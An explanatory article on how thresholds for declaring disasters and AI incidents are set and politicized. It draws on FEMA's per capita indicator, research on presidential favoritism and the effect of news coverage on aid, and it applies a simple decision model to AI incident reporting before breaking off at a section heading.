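# How thresholds for declaring an AI incident or emergency are set and politicized

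## What is a declaration threshold?

A declaration is an official act that puts an event in a legal category and so triggers funding, duties or powers. When a US president declares a flood a major disaster, the flooded towns become eligible for federal funds. When a company reports a failure of its AI system as a "serious incident" under the European Union's AI Act, a regulator gets involved. Each of these acts has a threshold, which is the level of harm, risk or capability at which the declaration should be made. Lawmakers or companies set the threshold, and someone then has to judge whether a given event has reached it. Both tasks require technical knowledge and leave room for politics.

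Thresholds for AI are recent. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that as of July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for incidents involving general-purpose AI (systems, such as chatbots, that can be used for many tasks). California and New York have since passed legislation. This history is too short to show how officials and companies behave when an event falls near a threshold. Disaster law has a much longer history. In *Political Disaster* (2011), the political scientist Andrew Reeves counted 914 presidential disaster declarations between 1981 and 2004, and researchers can check those decisions against independent estimates of the damage.

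### From event to declaration

An event becomes a declaration in five steps, and politics can enter at any of them.

1. Someone measures the event. An official counts wrecked houses, or an engineer tests what an AI model can do. The result depends partly on who does the counting and how hard they look.
2. A definition sorts the event into a legal category or leaves it out. Legislators choose the words, and officials later stretch or narrow them.
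3. The measurement meets a trigger, the observable fact that, under the rules, shows that the event has reached the threshold. Whoever sets the trigger settles in advance which places or companies will qualify.
4. A person or body decides. Many laws give the decider discretion, which is the legal freedom to declare or not, whatever the measurements say. A decider with discretion can weigh votes, allies and embarrassment along with the damage.
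5. Consequences follow. Officials may still choose how much money flows, to whom and how fast. Large consequences also give everyone involved more reason to fight over the earlier steps.

Some laws remove the fourth step by using a rule-based trigger, which takes effect automatically when a measurement reaches a set value. American disaster law sets a number at the third step but leaves the decision at the fourth discretionary.

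### How a president declares a major disaster

Federal disaster aid in the United States is governed by the Stafford Act of 1988, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) administers and which provides for two kinds of declaration. An emergency declaration brings limited aid and can be made before a storm hits. In certain circumstances, the president can make one without a request. A major disaster declaration makes a much wider range of aid available, but according to FEMA's *Stafford Act* training page, the president can make one only after a governor or tribal chief executive requests it.

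Whether an event counts as a major disaster in the United States depends partly on the president's judgment. A guide from the Office of Rep. Womack, a member of Congress from Arkansas, defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe, such as a volcanic eruption, landslide or drought, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause, that "the President believes" has done damage beyond the combined capabilities of state and local governments. Presidents have sometimes interpreted this definition broadly. Harvard Magazine's *The Politics of Disaster* notes that George H.W. Bush declared a disaster after the Los Angeles riots of 1992, and that Bill Clinton declared one in 1994 for the salmon industry in three western states.

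*Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (Stienstra, Horn and colleagues, 2026), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the procedure. Local and state emergency managers first estimate the damage and its cost. If the governor thinks the state cannot cope, FEMA can join state and local officials in a preliminary damage assessment. The teams estimate repair costs and insurance coverage, and they record casualties, displaced people and interrupted services. This work can take weeks. FEMA's role is largely to check state and local figures. In a 2022 law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Procedure for declaration*, Congress described FEMA staff as validating the information those officials had gathered.

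The governor then sends a request, generally within thirty days of the event. It must be based on a finding that an effective response is "beyond the capabilities of the state and the affected local governments." That phrase is the legal threshold. It can't be measured directly, so FEMA uses a trigger instead.

The trigger for Public Assistance, FEMA's aid for rebuilding roads, public buildings and similar facilities, is the per capita indicator. FEMA divides the estimated cost of the aid by the state's population and compares the result with a set figure. The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Factors considered when evaluating a Governor's request for a major disaster declaration*, sets a base of $1 per resident, adjusted each year for inflation, and a minimum of $1 million in damage per disaster. FEMA's *Per Capita Impact Indicator and Project Thresholds* lists the figure as $1.11 in fiscal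 year 2004 and $1.89 in 2025. It was $1.94 in fiscal 2026, with a separate indicator of $4.86 for counties. Since October 1, 2026, it has been $2.01 for states and $5.03 for counties, according to PRIA's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026), a summary of federal notices. People often call these figures "thresholds," though strictly they are evidence that a state has passed the threshold.

For example, after a severe winter storm in February 2026, the damage assessment in Delaware found $4,037,306 in eligible costs. That was $4.08 for each of the state's 989,948 residents, about twice the state indicator. Of the three counties in the request, Kent ($6.54 per resident) and Sussex ($10.58) also exceeded the county indicator, while New Castle, which has more than half the state's population, came to $0.50. On May 29, President Trump declared a major disaster and made Public Assistance available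 only to Kent and Sussex.

Besides the indicator, FEMA considers whether damage is heavily concentrated in a few places, whether the state has had other disasters in the past twelve months, and whether other federal programs fit the need better. It subtracts insurance that was in force or that the law required, and it gives credit for building codes and other measures that reduced the damage. In 2018 Congress told the agency to give more weight to severe local damage and to repeated disasters. These factors are sensible, but they mean that two careful reviewers could make different recommendations from the same damage figures.

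FEMA's recommendation goes to the president, who alone decides. Under the Act, the president "may declare" a major disaster. Reeves points out that the president needs no approval from Congress and does not have to explain a refusal. Outsiders can see only part of the basis for the decision. The Congressional Research Service noted in a 2013–14 primer that FEMA had published damage figures since 2008 but did not make its recommendations public.

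In 42 U.S.C. § 5163, Congress also prohibited denying an area aid only because of a formula or sliding scale that uses income or population. FEMA may use its indicator as one factor among several, but it cannot reject a request because of a low figure alone, though a high figure does not entitle a state to aid.

Illinois encountered that gap in 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker requested aid for eight counties after storms and floods in August. Szalinski (2026) reported in *Documents show state's disaster request met FEMA's threshold* that the state estimated the damage at $27.6 million. At $1.94 per resident, the indicator comes to $24.9 million, based on the 2020 population of 12,812,508 that the state's emergency agency, IEMA-OHS, uses in its guidance. The state's estimate was about 11 percent higher. FEMA ruled aid "not warranted" and gave no reason. Neighboring Indiana had received a declaration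 for the same weather system on August 25.

This refusal alone cannot show whether the decision was political. An Associated Press analysis, summarized in Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026), found that denials fell disproportionately on Democratic-led states, but Delaware, which also has a Democratic governor, got its declaration. Only four of the eight Illinois counties met the county indicator. The $27.6 million figure comes from the state's documents. FEMA had assessed the public damage virtually, and Illinois wanted inspectors on the ground because it expected them to find more in Cook County. Pritzker appealed the denial.

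Stienstra and colleagues cite a FEMA count showing that 494 of the 589 disasters declared from 2005 to 2014, or 84 percent, had exceeded the state indicator. The count covers only events that presidents declared, so it leaves out states that exceeded the indicator but received no declaration. The same analysts found that since January 2025, costs above the indicator no longer consistently lead to a declaration.

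The president's declaration names the counties and types of aid covered, and not every program opens each time. The federal government normally pays 75 percent of eligible public costs. In very large disasters, FEMA can recommend raising that share to as much as 90 percent, using a second per capita figure. FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026) sets that figure at $189 for 2026, nearly a hundred times the damage per person that makes a state a candidate for a declaration.

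### A simple model of the decision

A small formula helps to show where politics can matter in a process like this one. Let s be the measured severity of an event, t the threshold, and v the decider's net political gain from declaring: the votes, goodwill or favorable coverage a declaration would bring, minus whatever it would cost. The decider declares if

s + v > t.

Suppose the threshold t is 10 and the political gain or loss v can range from −2 to +2. An event with a severity of 5 never gets a declaration, because the greatest political gain raises the sum only to 7, while an event with a severity of 15 always gets one, because the greatest political loss lowers the sum only to 13. Politics can change the outcome only in marginal cases, where the severity s is close to the threshold, between 8 and 12.

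| Severity (s) | Political gain (v) | s + v | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2 | 7 | Refuse | Correct |
| 9 | −1 | 8 | Refuse | Correct |
| 9 | +1.5 | 10.5 | Declare | Over-declaration |
| 11 | −1.5 | 9.5 | Refuse | Under-declaration |
| 11 | +1 | 12 | Declare | Correct |
| 15 | −2 | 13 | Declare | Correct |

The table contains two kinds of error. Over-declaration means declaring an event that falls short of the threshold. In disaster policy, this means federal money goes toward damage that a state could have covered. Under-declaration means failing to declare or report an event that meets the threshold, so people don't get the help, or a regulator doesn't get the information, that they were entitled to under the rules.

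Errors can be rare even when politics sways every decider. If severities are spread evenly from 0 to 20, and v is spread evenly over its range and independent of severity, one case in five falls in the marginal band. Within that band, v often favors the right decision or is too small to change the outcome, so only a quarter of the decisions are wrong, or one in twenty of all decisions. If the political stakes grow, so that v runs from −5 to +5, the band widens to 5 to 15 and the errors rise to one in eight. Severity would still be the best predictor of the outcome in both cases. This is consistent with what Reeves told Harvard Magazine, that actual need predicts a declaration better than anything else and that electoral considerations come in when the need is unclear.

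Politics can also affect s and t. A friendly or hostile damage assessment changes s for one event, while a lobbying campaign that moves the indicator changes t for every later event. The two can look alike from the outside, as FEMA's figures on aid to households show. FEMA divides the expected cost of that aid in dollars by the state's taxable resources in millions of dollars. Stienstra and colleagues give the example of the August 2025 floods in Wisconsin, where $33.1 million divided by 461,100 gave a ratio of 71.9, and the president approved the aid. From 2008 to 2016, 85 percent of requests with a ratio above 25 succeeded, compared with 45 percent of those between 10 and 25 and 10 percent of those below 10.

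Under a strict rule, approvals would jump from none to all at a single value. The actual rates climb gradually, as the model predicts. Politics is only one possible cause, because FEMA also weighs deaths, lost jobs and damage to hospitals and water systems, and imprecise measurement would also make the climb gradual. For 2020 through 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found higher approval rates in all three ranges. Presidents may have gained more from approving requests in those years, or the working threshold may have dropped, but approval rates alone are not enough to determine which.

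### Three thresholds for AI

AI governance has three such thresholds, each with its own decision-maker. The company behind a system makes the first decision about incident reporting, because it must judge whether an event meets the legal definition (a "critical safety incident" in California and New York, a "serious incident" in the European Union) before telling the authorities. Capability thresholds are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards, and the developer usually decides whether a system has reached one, based on its own tests and safety policy. A head of government decides whether to use emergency powers. In the United States, that is the president, acting under statutes that Congress wrote with other dangers in mind.

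AI incidents are harder to define and measure than floods. Wei and Heim observed that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. They count both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Near misses can't be measured by repair costs per person because there is no damage to repair.

In Delaware, state and local officials counted the damage, FEMA checked the count and the president decided, but a single AI developer may do the measuring, sorting and deciding itself. A governor wants the declaration because it brings money, and will complain in public about a refusal, as Pritzker did. A company that reports an incident can expect scrutiny and perhaps lawsuits, so its v will often be negative. The model then predicts mostly under-declaration. If a company never reports an incident, there is no rejected request for a journalist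 to find.

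## Do disaster declarations follow damage or votes?

Disaster declarations mainly follow damage. Researchers who measure damage independently find that worse disasters bring more declarations, and most of them also find that presidents favor some places over others when the damage is similar. They disagree about how large that favoritism is and whether it benefits states that could swing the next election or places that the president's own party governs.

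To separate the effects of damage and politics on disaster declarations, researchers need a measure of damage that doesn't come from the officials who make the decisions. Researchers who rely on FEMA's own estimates will miss any bias in them, and without any measure of damage, they can mistake a run of bad storms for favoritism.

### Comparing states

*The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments* (2003), by the economists Thomas Garrett and Russell Sobel, gives the best-known estimate of political influence on disaster relief, and one of the largest. It models how often presidents declared disasters in each state and how much money followed, and attributes nearly half of all relief from 1991 to 1999 to politics rather than need. Presidents declared disasters more often in states that mattered to their re-election, and states with members on the congressional committees that oversee FEMA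 received more money.

Such a figure is only as reliable as the model's measure of need, because any need the model misses can be mistaken for political influence. For example, members of Congress from states that often flood have good reason to seek a seat on a committee overseeing FEMA. Their states would receive more money even if the seats had no influence.

Reeves measured damage using data from Property Claims Service, a private firm that collects data for insurers. The firm designates a weather event a catastrophe when it causes at least $25 million in insured losses, a threshold the firm has adjusted for inflation. For each state and year from 1981 to 2004, Reeves compared the number of presidential declarations with the number of catastrophes and the size of the losses. He also accounted for income per resident, the party of the governor and members of Congress, and how competitive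 the state was in presidential elections, which he measured by the losing party's average share of the vote over the previous three elections.

For the years after 1988, his model predicts 0.87 declarations a year in a highly competitive state and 0.43 in an uncompetitive one, other things being equal. The uncertainty ranges (0.73 to 1.03 and 0.29 to 0.64) do not overlap. His coefficients also imply about 45 percent more declarations in the fourth year of a presidential term, the election year, than in the first. The party of the governor and of the state's members of Congress made no clear difference.

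However, the doubling compares states near opposite ends of the scale, and most states lie much closer together. Reeves's coefficients imply that a state one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely values are spread) more competitive than another can expect a little under 20 percent more declarations, while a state with one standard deviation more catastrophes can expect about 40 percent more. This supports his remark to Harvard Magazine that need is the best predictor. The marginal cases the magazine mentions were small by the standards of federal relief. For example, a 1994 "deep freeze" in Michigan brought less than $6 million in aid.

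Some of Reeves's other results make the electoral explanation less certain. When he measured competitiveness by the latest election alone, or by experts' lists of battleground states, he generally found no significant effect. He infers that presidents respond to a state's long-term record of competitiveness, but a president looking for votes would presumably also consider the current lists. Insured losses are also an imperfect measure of damage. In 91 of the 1,200 combinations of state and year, a president declared a disaster although insurers had recorded no catastrophe. Excluding those cases did not change the main results.

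His data also cover only the declarations that presidents made, not the requests they refused. Berlemann, Eckmann and Eurich (2024), in *Make it Burn?*, summarize a 2015 study by John Gasper that examined refusals. Gasper found that presidents were less likely to refuse a request when the damage was greater, and that in election years they applied a lower threshold in closely contested states.

Reeves found no link between competitiveness and declarations before 1989. The Stafford Act, passed in November 1988, increased the aid that a declaration could bring and widened the president's discretion. Declarations rose from an average of 20.5 a year in 1981–1988 to 46.9 in 1989–2004. The law plausibly led presidents to use declarations more politically, but it took effect just as Ronald Reagan left office. Reeves acknowledges that the change could partly reflect differences between Reagan and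 his successors.

Richard Sylves and Zoltán Búzás examined decisions from 1953 to 2003 and reported in 2007 that a state's partisanship had no significant effect on its chances of approval. Reeves objects that they had no objective measure of damage, but he found no significant effect of party either. Kriner and Reeves (2015), in *Presidential Particularism in Disaster Declarations and Military Base Closures*, nevertheless argue that presidents have strong partisan as well as electoral reasons to put some constituencies first. These findings may be compatible if party matters only in some disasters and averaging over all of them hides its effect.

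### Favoritism after medium-sized disasters

Schneider and Kunze (2025), in *Disastrous Discretion*, tested this idea with the hurricanes that struck the United States from 1965 to 2018. A hurricane's path and strength don't depend on local politics, and political control of an area changes over time. This let them compare how presidents treated areas hit by similar storms when the president's party governed those areas and when it did not.

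The study found no bias after very weak or very strong hurricanes. After hurricanes of medium intensity, areas governed by the president's party received up to twice as many declarations as other areas.

The s + v model predicts this hump because politics can change the decision only in marginal cases. But the hump doesn't show what v consists of. A president might want to help allies, trust their accounts of the damage, or hear from them more often.

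The hump also explains why studies that average over all disasters can find so little bias: politics could change only a few of the decisions they pool. A working-paper version, *Disastrous Discretion* (2021), reported that the bias at its peak was up to eight times the average estimate.

This bias has a modest effect on spending. Schneider and Kunze estimate that it explains 8.3 percent of relief spending, or about $400 million a year, far below Garrett and Sobel's figure of nearly half. Schneider and Kunze looked at party ties, while Garrett and Sobel looked at electoral importance and committee seats. Even so, Schneider and Kunze's newer study has the stronger design, and other political influences would have to be several times as large as party ties to bring the total near half.

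The bias does not necessarily come from the president. In *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, Farkas and Kim (2025) studied an earlier step, the preliminary damage assessment, in which FEMA staff and state officials decide which counties to list as needing aid. They compared counties in 133 flood disasters since 2008, whereas most previous studies, including one by Thomas Husted and David Nickerson (2014), compared whole states.

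To measure how badly each county had flooded without relying on damage reports, the researchers used a hydrological model, which estimates daily river flow from rainfall, soil and terrain. Because large rivers carry more water than small ones, they compared each area's peak flow with its own history. They counted an area as flooded if the flow exceeded the level expected about once every year and a half, then added up the value of the housing in the flooded parts of each county.

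Worse flooding made a county more likely to appear on the list. But after an average flood, a county whose vote margin for the president was one standard deviation lower was 4 percentage points less likely to be listed. The gap shrank as floods grew more severe and disappeared in the worst ones, the same pattern that Schneider and Kunze found for hurricanes. The county's vote for governor showed no similar effect, which makes it less likely that state officials were responsible for the gap.

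The bias also varied with the type of aid and the official in charge. Spending on "protective measures", where officials have more room for judgment, was biased, while spending on debris removal showed no significant bias. The bias was significantly smaller when a career civil servant, rather than a political appointee, oversaw the assessment. Farkas and Kim found no significant effect of congressional oversight committees, which is further reason to doubt the weight Garrett and Sobel gave to committee seats.

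Their study includes only disasters that the president went on to declare, so it can show that officials left some counties off the list but not how often an entire request failed. It still matters for interpreting other evidence, because if staff lower the measured severity s for some counties, even a president who treats every damage report alike will pass the bias on.

### How voters respond to relief

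Presidents have a reason to care about disaster declarations if voters do. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for preparedness spending before one. This gives presidents an incentive to be generous after a disaster and to neglect measures that would have reduced the damage. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saves about $15 in future damage.

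Reeves found that in presidential elections from 1984 to 2004, each declaration in a state between January 1 and election day was associated with a gain of about 1.3 percentage points for the president or the candidate of the president's party. In a second version of the model, which allows for diminishing returns, the gain was 2.2 points for one declaration and 3.1 for two. Because almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the winner, a gain of that size can change the outcome in a close state but not in one the president will win or lose by 20 points. If presidents take this into account, they should be more likely to approve borderline requests from competitive states.

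In *Make it Rain?* (2011), John Gasper and Andrew Reeves studied county results in presidential and gubernatorial elections from 1970 to 2006. They found that voters punish both presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but respond much more strongly to what those officials do about it. When a president rejected a governor's request for aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained them, which suggests that governors have little to lose by asking.

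The evidence on how voters respond to disaster aid is weaker than it once appeared. Berlemann and colleagues point out that two studies, one by Healy and Malhotra and the other by Gasper and Reeves, relied on the same database of weather damage. In 2023 the economist Justin Gallagher argued that the findings of both studies resulted mainly from how they handled missing entries in that database. Reeves's estimate for states doesn't depend on the database, but his model of the vote includes no measure of damage, so it can't separate voters' response to the aid from their response to the disaster.

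Berlemann and colleagues combined maps of wildfires with Gallup's daily national surveys of Barack Obama's job approval. Approval rose in places where Obama had granted aid. The gain was temporary and came almost entirely from people with no party affiliation. Approval did not fall where he had refused aid, which conflicts with Gasper and Reeves's finding that presidents lose votes by refusing.

These results cover one president and one type of disaster. If they hold more widely, v is positive for granting aid and close to zero for refusing it, so presidents should lean toward over-declaration. Their decisions up to 2024 broadly fit that prediction. The FEMA count for 2005 to 2014 showed that they sometimes declared disasters whose costs had not exceeded the state indicator, though some of those may have qualified on other grounds. *It's three times harder for blue states to get disaster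 funding* (Frank, 2026), an E&E News report using agency records going back to 2007, found that every president from George W. Bush through Joe Biden had approved every request for Public Assistance when FEMA put the costs above the indicator.

### The refusals of 2025 and 2026

That record ended on April 11, 2025, when President Trump rejected a request from Washington State. According to the Associated Press analysis *Trump approves 80% of GOP disaster aid — and 60% for Democrats* (Lieb and Wildeman, 2026), by July 2026 he had approved about 65 requests for major disaster declarations in his second term and denied more than two dozen. He had denied a larger share of requests than any president since 1989, the first year in the analysis.

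Trump had approved 80 percent of requests from Republican governors and about 60 percent of those from Democratic governors. He had approved more than three-quarters of requests from states that voted for him in 2024 and less than half of those from states that did not. In his first term, by contrast, he approved a larger share of requests from states that had voted against him than from states that had voted for him. In his second term, Obama approved the same share of requests from states that had voted for and against him, but a somewhat larger share from Democratic governors than from Republican ones. Abigail Jackson, a White House spokesperson, told the AP that "there is no politicization to the President's decisions on disaster relief."

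Other analysts grouped the states differently. Frank compared states where one party held the governorship and both Senate seats. Andrew Rumbach of the Urban Institute, a nonpartisan research group, grouped states by their 2024 presidential vote. His count appears in AM 920 The Answer's *Trump again rejects Colorado amid accusations of playing politics with disaster aid*.

| Presidential term | States grouped by | Approved, president's side | Approved, other side | Analysis |
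|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, second | Governor's party | 87% | 79% | Lieb and Wildeman |
| Trump, first | Governor and both senators | 89% | 93% | Frank |
| Trump, second | Governor's party | 80% | about 60% | Lieb and Wildeman |
| Trump, second | 2024 presidential vote | over 75% | under 50% | Lieb and Wildeman |
| Trump, second | 2024 presidential vote | 84% | 42% | Rumbach, in AM 920 The Answer |
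| Trump, second | Governor and both senators | 89% | 23% | Frank |

The gap is smallest when analysts sort states by governor alone, probably because some Democrats govern states that voted for Trump, such as Kansas. When Trump announced $5.7 million for Kansas in September 2025, he thanked its Republican senators and House members but did not mention Laura Kelly, the Democratic governor who had made the request.

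These percentages are based on few requests. Frank counted ten denials for Democratic-led states by March 2026, which at an approval rate of 23 percent implies only 13 requests. Rumbach had about 60 requests from all states and was unsure whether politics had clearly played a part. Chance is still unlikely to explain the 42-point gap he found. If the 60 requests were split evenly between the two groups and all had the same chance of approval, a gap that large would arise about once in a thousand tries. The true probability is higher because one storm can lead several states to apply and the president sometimes decides requests in batches.

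The AP compared raw approval rates and reported no adjustment for damage, so the two groups' requests may not have been comparable. If Democratic-led states had asked for help with smaller disasters, an even-handed president would have turned them down more often.

Frank compared the damage in denied requests with FEMA's threshold and found that, by March 2026, Trump had denied nine requests for Public Assistance in which FEMA had found enough damage to qualify. Six came from Democratic-led states, two from states with divided leadership and one from a Republican-led state, Nebraska. Trump had also denied Illinois aid for households after FEMA documented $46 million in damage to homes from one storm and $83 million from another. So low damage does not explain most of the refusals to Democratic-led states. A full adjustment for severity, which this comparison does not make, would compare every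 request, approved or denied, with others of similar severity.

Snow may account for part of the pattern. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under Obama, told Government Executive (2026) that many of the rejected requests were for snow. In July 2026 Trump turned down requests from Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Rhode Island for aid after a February snowstorm. But Frank (2026) later reported, from state documents and emails, that regional offices of FEMA and the government's weather agency, NOAA, had determined that the states met the thresholds for aid. Democratic-led Delaware had received its declaration for a winter storm, so neither snow nor party explains all of these decisions.

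The administration may instead have raised the threshold for everyone. Jackson told E&E News that the president reviews requests more thoroughly than his predecessors did and that the days of "rubber stamping FEMA recommendations" were over. MaryAnn Tierney, a former senior FEMA official, also saw the denials as part of a policy to declare fewer disasters. Rumbach, in *A New Politics of Federal Disaster Declarations?*, considered the data too limited to show whether such a policy or partisanship explained the denials.

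On March 18, 2025, Trump approved aid for Oklahoma, where FEMA's damage estimate exceeded the threshold by less than $40,000. Less than four weeks later he refused aid to Washington State, where FEMA had documented $34 million in damage against a threshold of $14.5 million. Favoritism would explain these decisions, but so would a stricter policy introduced between the two dates. A higher threshold explains the later record less well. It should also have led to denials for Republican-led states with marginal requests, but by March 2026 Republican-led states had an approval rate of 89 percent, the same as in Trump's first term.

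Washington's case also doesn't fit the older research, in which bias appeared only near the middle of the scale. Its damage was 2.3 times the indicator. If the threshold t is 10, as before, severity would be about 23, and politics would have to count against approval by more than 13 to produce a refusal. Either t had risen steeply or politics mattered far more than in any period that Reeves or Schneider and Kunze studied. However, the indicator is set low, and $34 million in damage is only about $4.40 per Washington resident. A president could reasonably doubt that this was beyond the state's means, though earlier presidents had not acted on that doubt.

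Trump has connected aid with votes. When he announced $25 million for Alaska in October 2025, he wrote that it was his honor to deliver for a state "which I won BIG in 2016, 2020, and 2024." Such posts are evidence of how he thinks about approvals, but they don't show why any particular request was refused. Officially, the administration has given no reasons beyond the standard wording that Illinois received.

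Frank found that the denials to Democratic-led states fell overwhelmingly on counties that had supported Trump in 2024, and concluded that Trump was targeting the states' leaders. Studies of earlier presidents, by contrast, found that competitive states or areas governed by the president's party got extra help. Both whom presidents favor and how strongly they favor them may have changed.

Outsiders have few ways to find out whether disaster declarations follow damage or votes. Federal disaster law doesn't allow states to challenge a refusal in court. In June 2026 a group of senators asked the White House budget office for its records on the decisions, in a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026). Then, at the end of October, FEMA removed the list of pending requests from its daily public briefing, where it had appeared since at least 2012.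 According to Inland News Today's *Trump administration stops disclosing disaster aid requests* (2026), the agency said it wanted the briefing to focus on monitoring incidents and supporting disaster operations. Analysts had used the list to calculate approval rates, which require a count of requests as well as declarations. Governors sometimes announce their requests, but tribes and territories rarely do.

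## What do news coverage and lobbying change?

News coverage can decide whether a borderline disaster gets aid, while lobbying has most clearly affected the threshold itself. The evidence on news comes from a strong natural experiment with foreign disasters. The evidence on lobbying is mostly documents spanning forty years, which show who objected to stricter rules and what happened next, but not how much difference the objections made.

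### How television news affected foreign aid

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine shootings. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US ambassador did not declare a disaster. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered a storm in India that killed 250 people and also affected 40,000. The ambassador declared that storm a disaster two days later, and its victims received American aid.

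In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) begin with these two storms, then study 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. An ambassador could declare a disaster if it was more than the affected community could cope with, if the community's representatives wanted help, and if responding was in the US government's interest. These criteria included no damage figure, so ambassadors had wide discretion. A declaration initially released up to $25,000 for most of the period, but more money could follow from the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance and other agencies. About one disaster in five received relief, and about one in ten appeared on the evening news.

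Disasters that made the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief. Much of that gap arose because worse disasters attract both news coverage and aid. When the researchers accounted for the number of people killed and affected, the gap shrank to 13 to 16 points. Even that could be too high, because deaths capture only part of a disaster's severity and officials who have already decided to help may tip off reporters.

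To isolate the effect of news, Eisensee and Strömberg needed something that changed a disaster's chance of coverage without changing its severity. They used two measures of competing news:

- **The Olympics.** The dates of the Games have no bearing on how many people a cyclone kills, but the Games take up time on the evening news.
- **News pressure.** This is the number of minutes that a typical network broadcast gave to its top three segments, averaged over the forty days after a disaster. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, the top three segments took up 16.5 minutes of a half-hour program.

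Neither measure was correlated with the number of people a disaster killed or affected, so differences in severity could not explain any drop in how often relief was given when other stories filled the news.

A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and about 6 points less likely to receive relief. When the top three news segments ran 2.4 minutes longer, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3.

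Two checks count against the possibility that big stories reduced relief by distracting officials as well as reporters. An ambassador dealing with an international crisis may have no time for a flood, but most Olympics make few demands on diplomats. The effect of the Olympics was just as strong when the researchers left out the four Summer Games that caused political disputes. They also dropped the third of each year's disasters that had struck when news pressure was highest. The estimated effect of news on relief hardly changed, though it became much less precise.

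The study's best-known result is that a disaster needed about six times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief in the busiest news period in the data as in the quietest. During the Olympics it needed about three times as many. The sixfold figure is large partly because relief responded only weakly to deaths. Ten times as many deaths raised the chance of relief by about 10 percentage points. Moving from the quietest news period to the busiest lowered it by about 8, so offsetting that drop took a large increase in deaths.

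News coverage had little effect on most relief decisions. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, for example, was certain to receive relief regardless of coverage, and many small disasters had almost no chance of it. Averaged over all disasters, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. But for disasters that made the news only when little else was happening, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate an effect of about 70 points. This estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be as low as 20 points, but the pattern still fits the s + v model.

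The study can't show which decisions were mistakes. The two Indian storms were almost equally severe, so either the ambassadorial decision to declare the first a disaster was wrong or the decision not to declare the second was, but there is no way to tell which without a numerical threshold. The study also doesn't identify why coverage mattered. Viewers may have pressed their representatives to act, or officials may have wanted favorable publicity or taken coverage as a sign that the public cared.

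### Which disasters make the news

Networks covered sudden, visible disasters far more often than slow ones. Eisensee and Strömberg calculated how many people would have to die in each type of disaster for it to be as likely to get coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one person, other things being equal.

| Type of disaster | Share in the news | Deaths needed to match one volcano death | Share receiving relief |
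|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Fire | 14% | 12 | 13% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

The food-shortage figure is the least reliable. The sample includes only 38 food shortages, and a change of one standard error in the underlying estimate would make the ratio about five times larger or smaller. The paper's introduction rounds this figure to 40,000 and applies it to droughts, but its table puts droughts at 2,395. The order of the list is more reliable than the exact ratios. A disaster in Africa also needed about 45 times as many deaths as one in Europe to have the same chance of coverage.

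The last column of the table shows that news coverage doesn't fully explain which disasters received relief. Droughts rarely made the evening news, yet they received relief more often than earthquakes or volcanic eruptions. They were also by far the deadliest, with an average of more than 18,000 deaths. A severe enough disaster could get relief without television coverage, though drought victims might have received more with it.

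Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage rose after disasters, but earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got more attention than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Coverage was also strongly related to the number of deaths. These results support the older findings about which disasters attract attention and extend them well beyond American television. The study did not test whether attention still leads to aid.

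The size of the effect on aid may have changed since 2002, when 82 percent of Americans named television as their main source of national and international news. The effect may also be smaller for disasters at home. Eisensee and Strömberg suggest that news could matter more in foreign policy because people have more direct information about domestic problems. A governor asking for aid also has a damage assessment to cite, which an ambassador often lacked.

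AI incidents are closer to the foreign disasters in this respect. Most people learn of a failure inside an AI company only if someone reports it, and officials have no agreed measure of its severity. Salience, or how much public and news attention an event receives, therefore probably matters a good deal in borderline cases. A sudden, dramatic failure would be more likely to be declared an incident or emergency than harm that builds up slowly, and any incident database compiled from news reports would have the same bias.

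### Lobbying for a single declaration

Lobbyists can try to change a single decision or the threshold that applies to every decision. A governor who wants a particular flood declared a disaster can call the White House, enlist the state's members of Congress and publicize the damage. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2006 law created an advocate to help small states through the declaration process, which suggests that lawmakers thought some states were at a disadvantage in making their case.

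The effect of this kind of lobbying is hard to measure. States with severe damage may lobby harder because they need more help, which would make lobbying look more effective than it is. But states with weak cases have more reason to lobby than states that are sure of approval, which would make it look less effective. A convincing study would need something that changes how hard a state lobbies without changing how much damage it has suffered, as the Olympics do for news coverage.

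Some persuasion also happens before there is a formal decision for researchers to study. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preliminary Damage Assessments for Major Disasters* (2017), governors may hold back a request for a major disaster declaration if early findings suggest it would be refused, partly because they can appeal only once and partly because a refusal may reflect badly on them.

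Holding a seat on a congressional committee is different from lobbying, so Garrett and Sobel's finding about committees is weak evidence of lobbying, though it is sometimes read that way. The evidence for local governments is weaker still. The official histories show cities, counties and state emergency managers objecting to stricter rules, but they don't estimate how much additional aid a government gets by lobbying. There is much less evidence on this than on news and elections.

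### How the damage indicator fell behind

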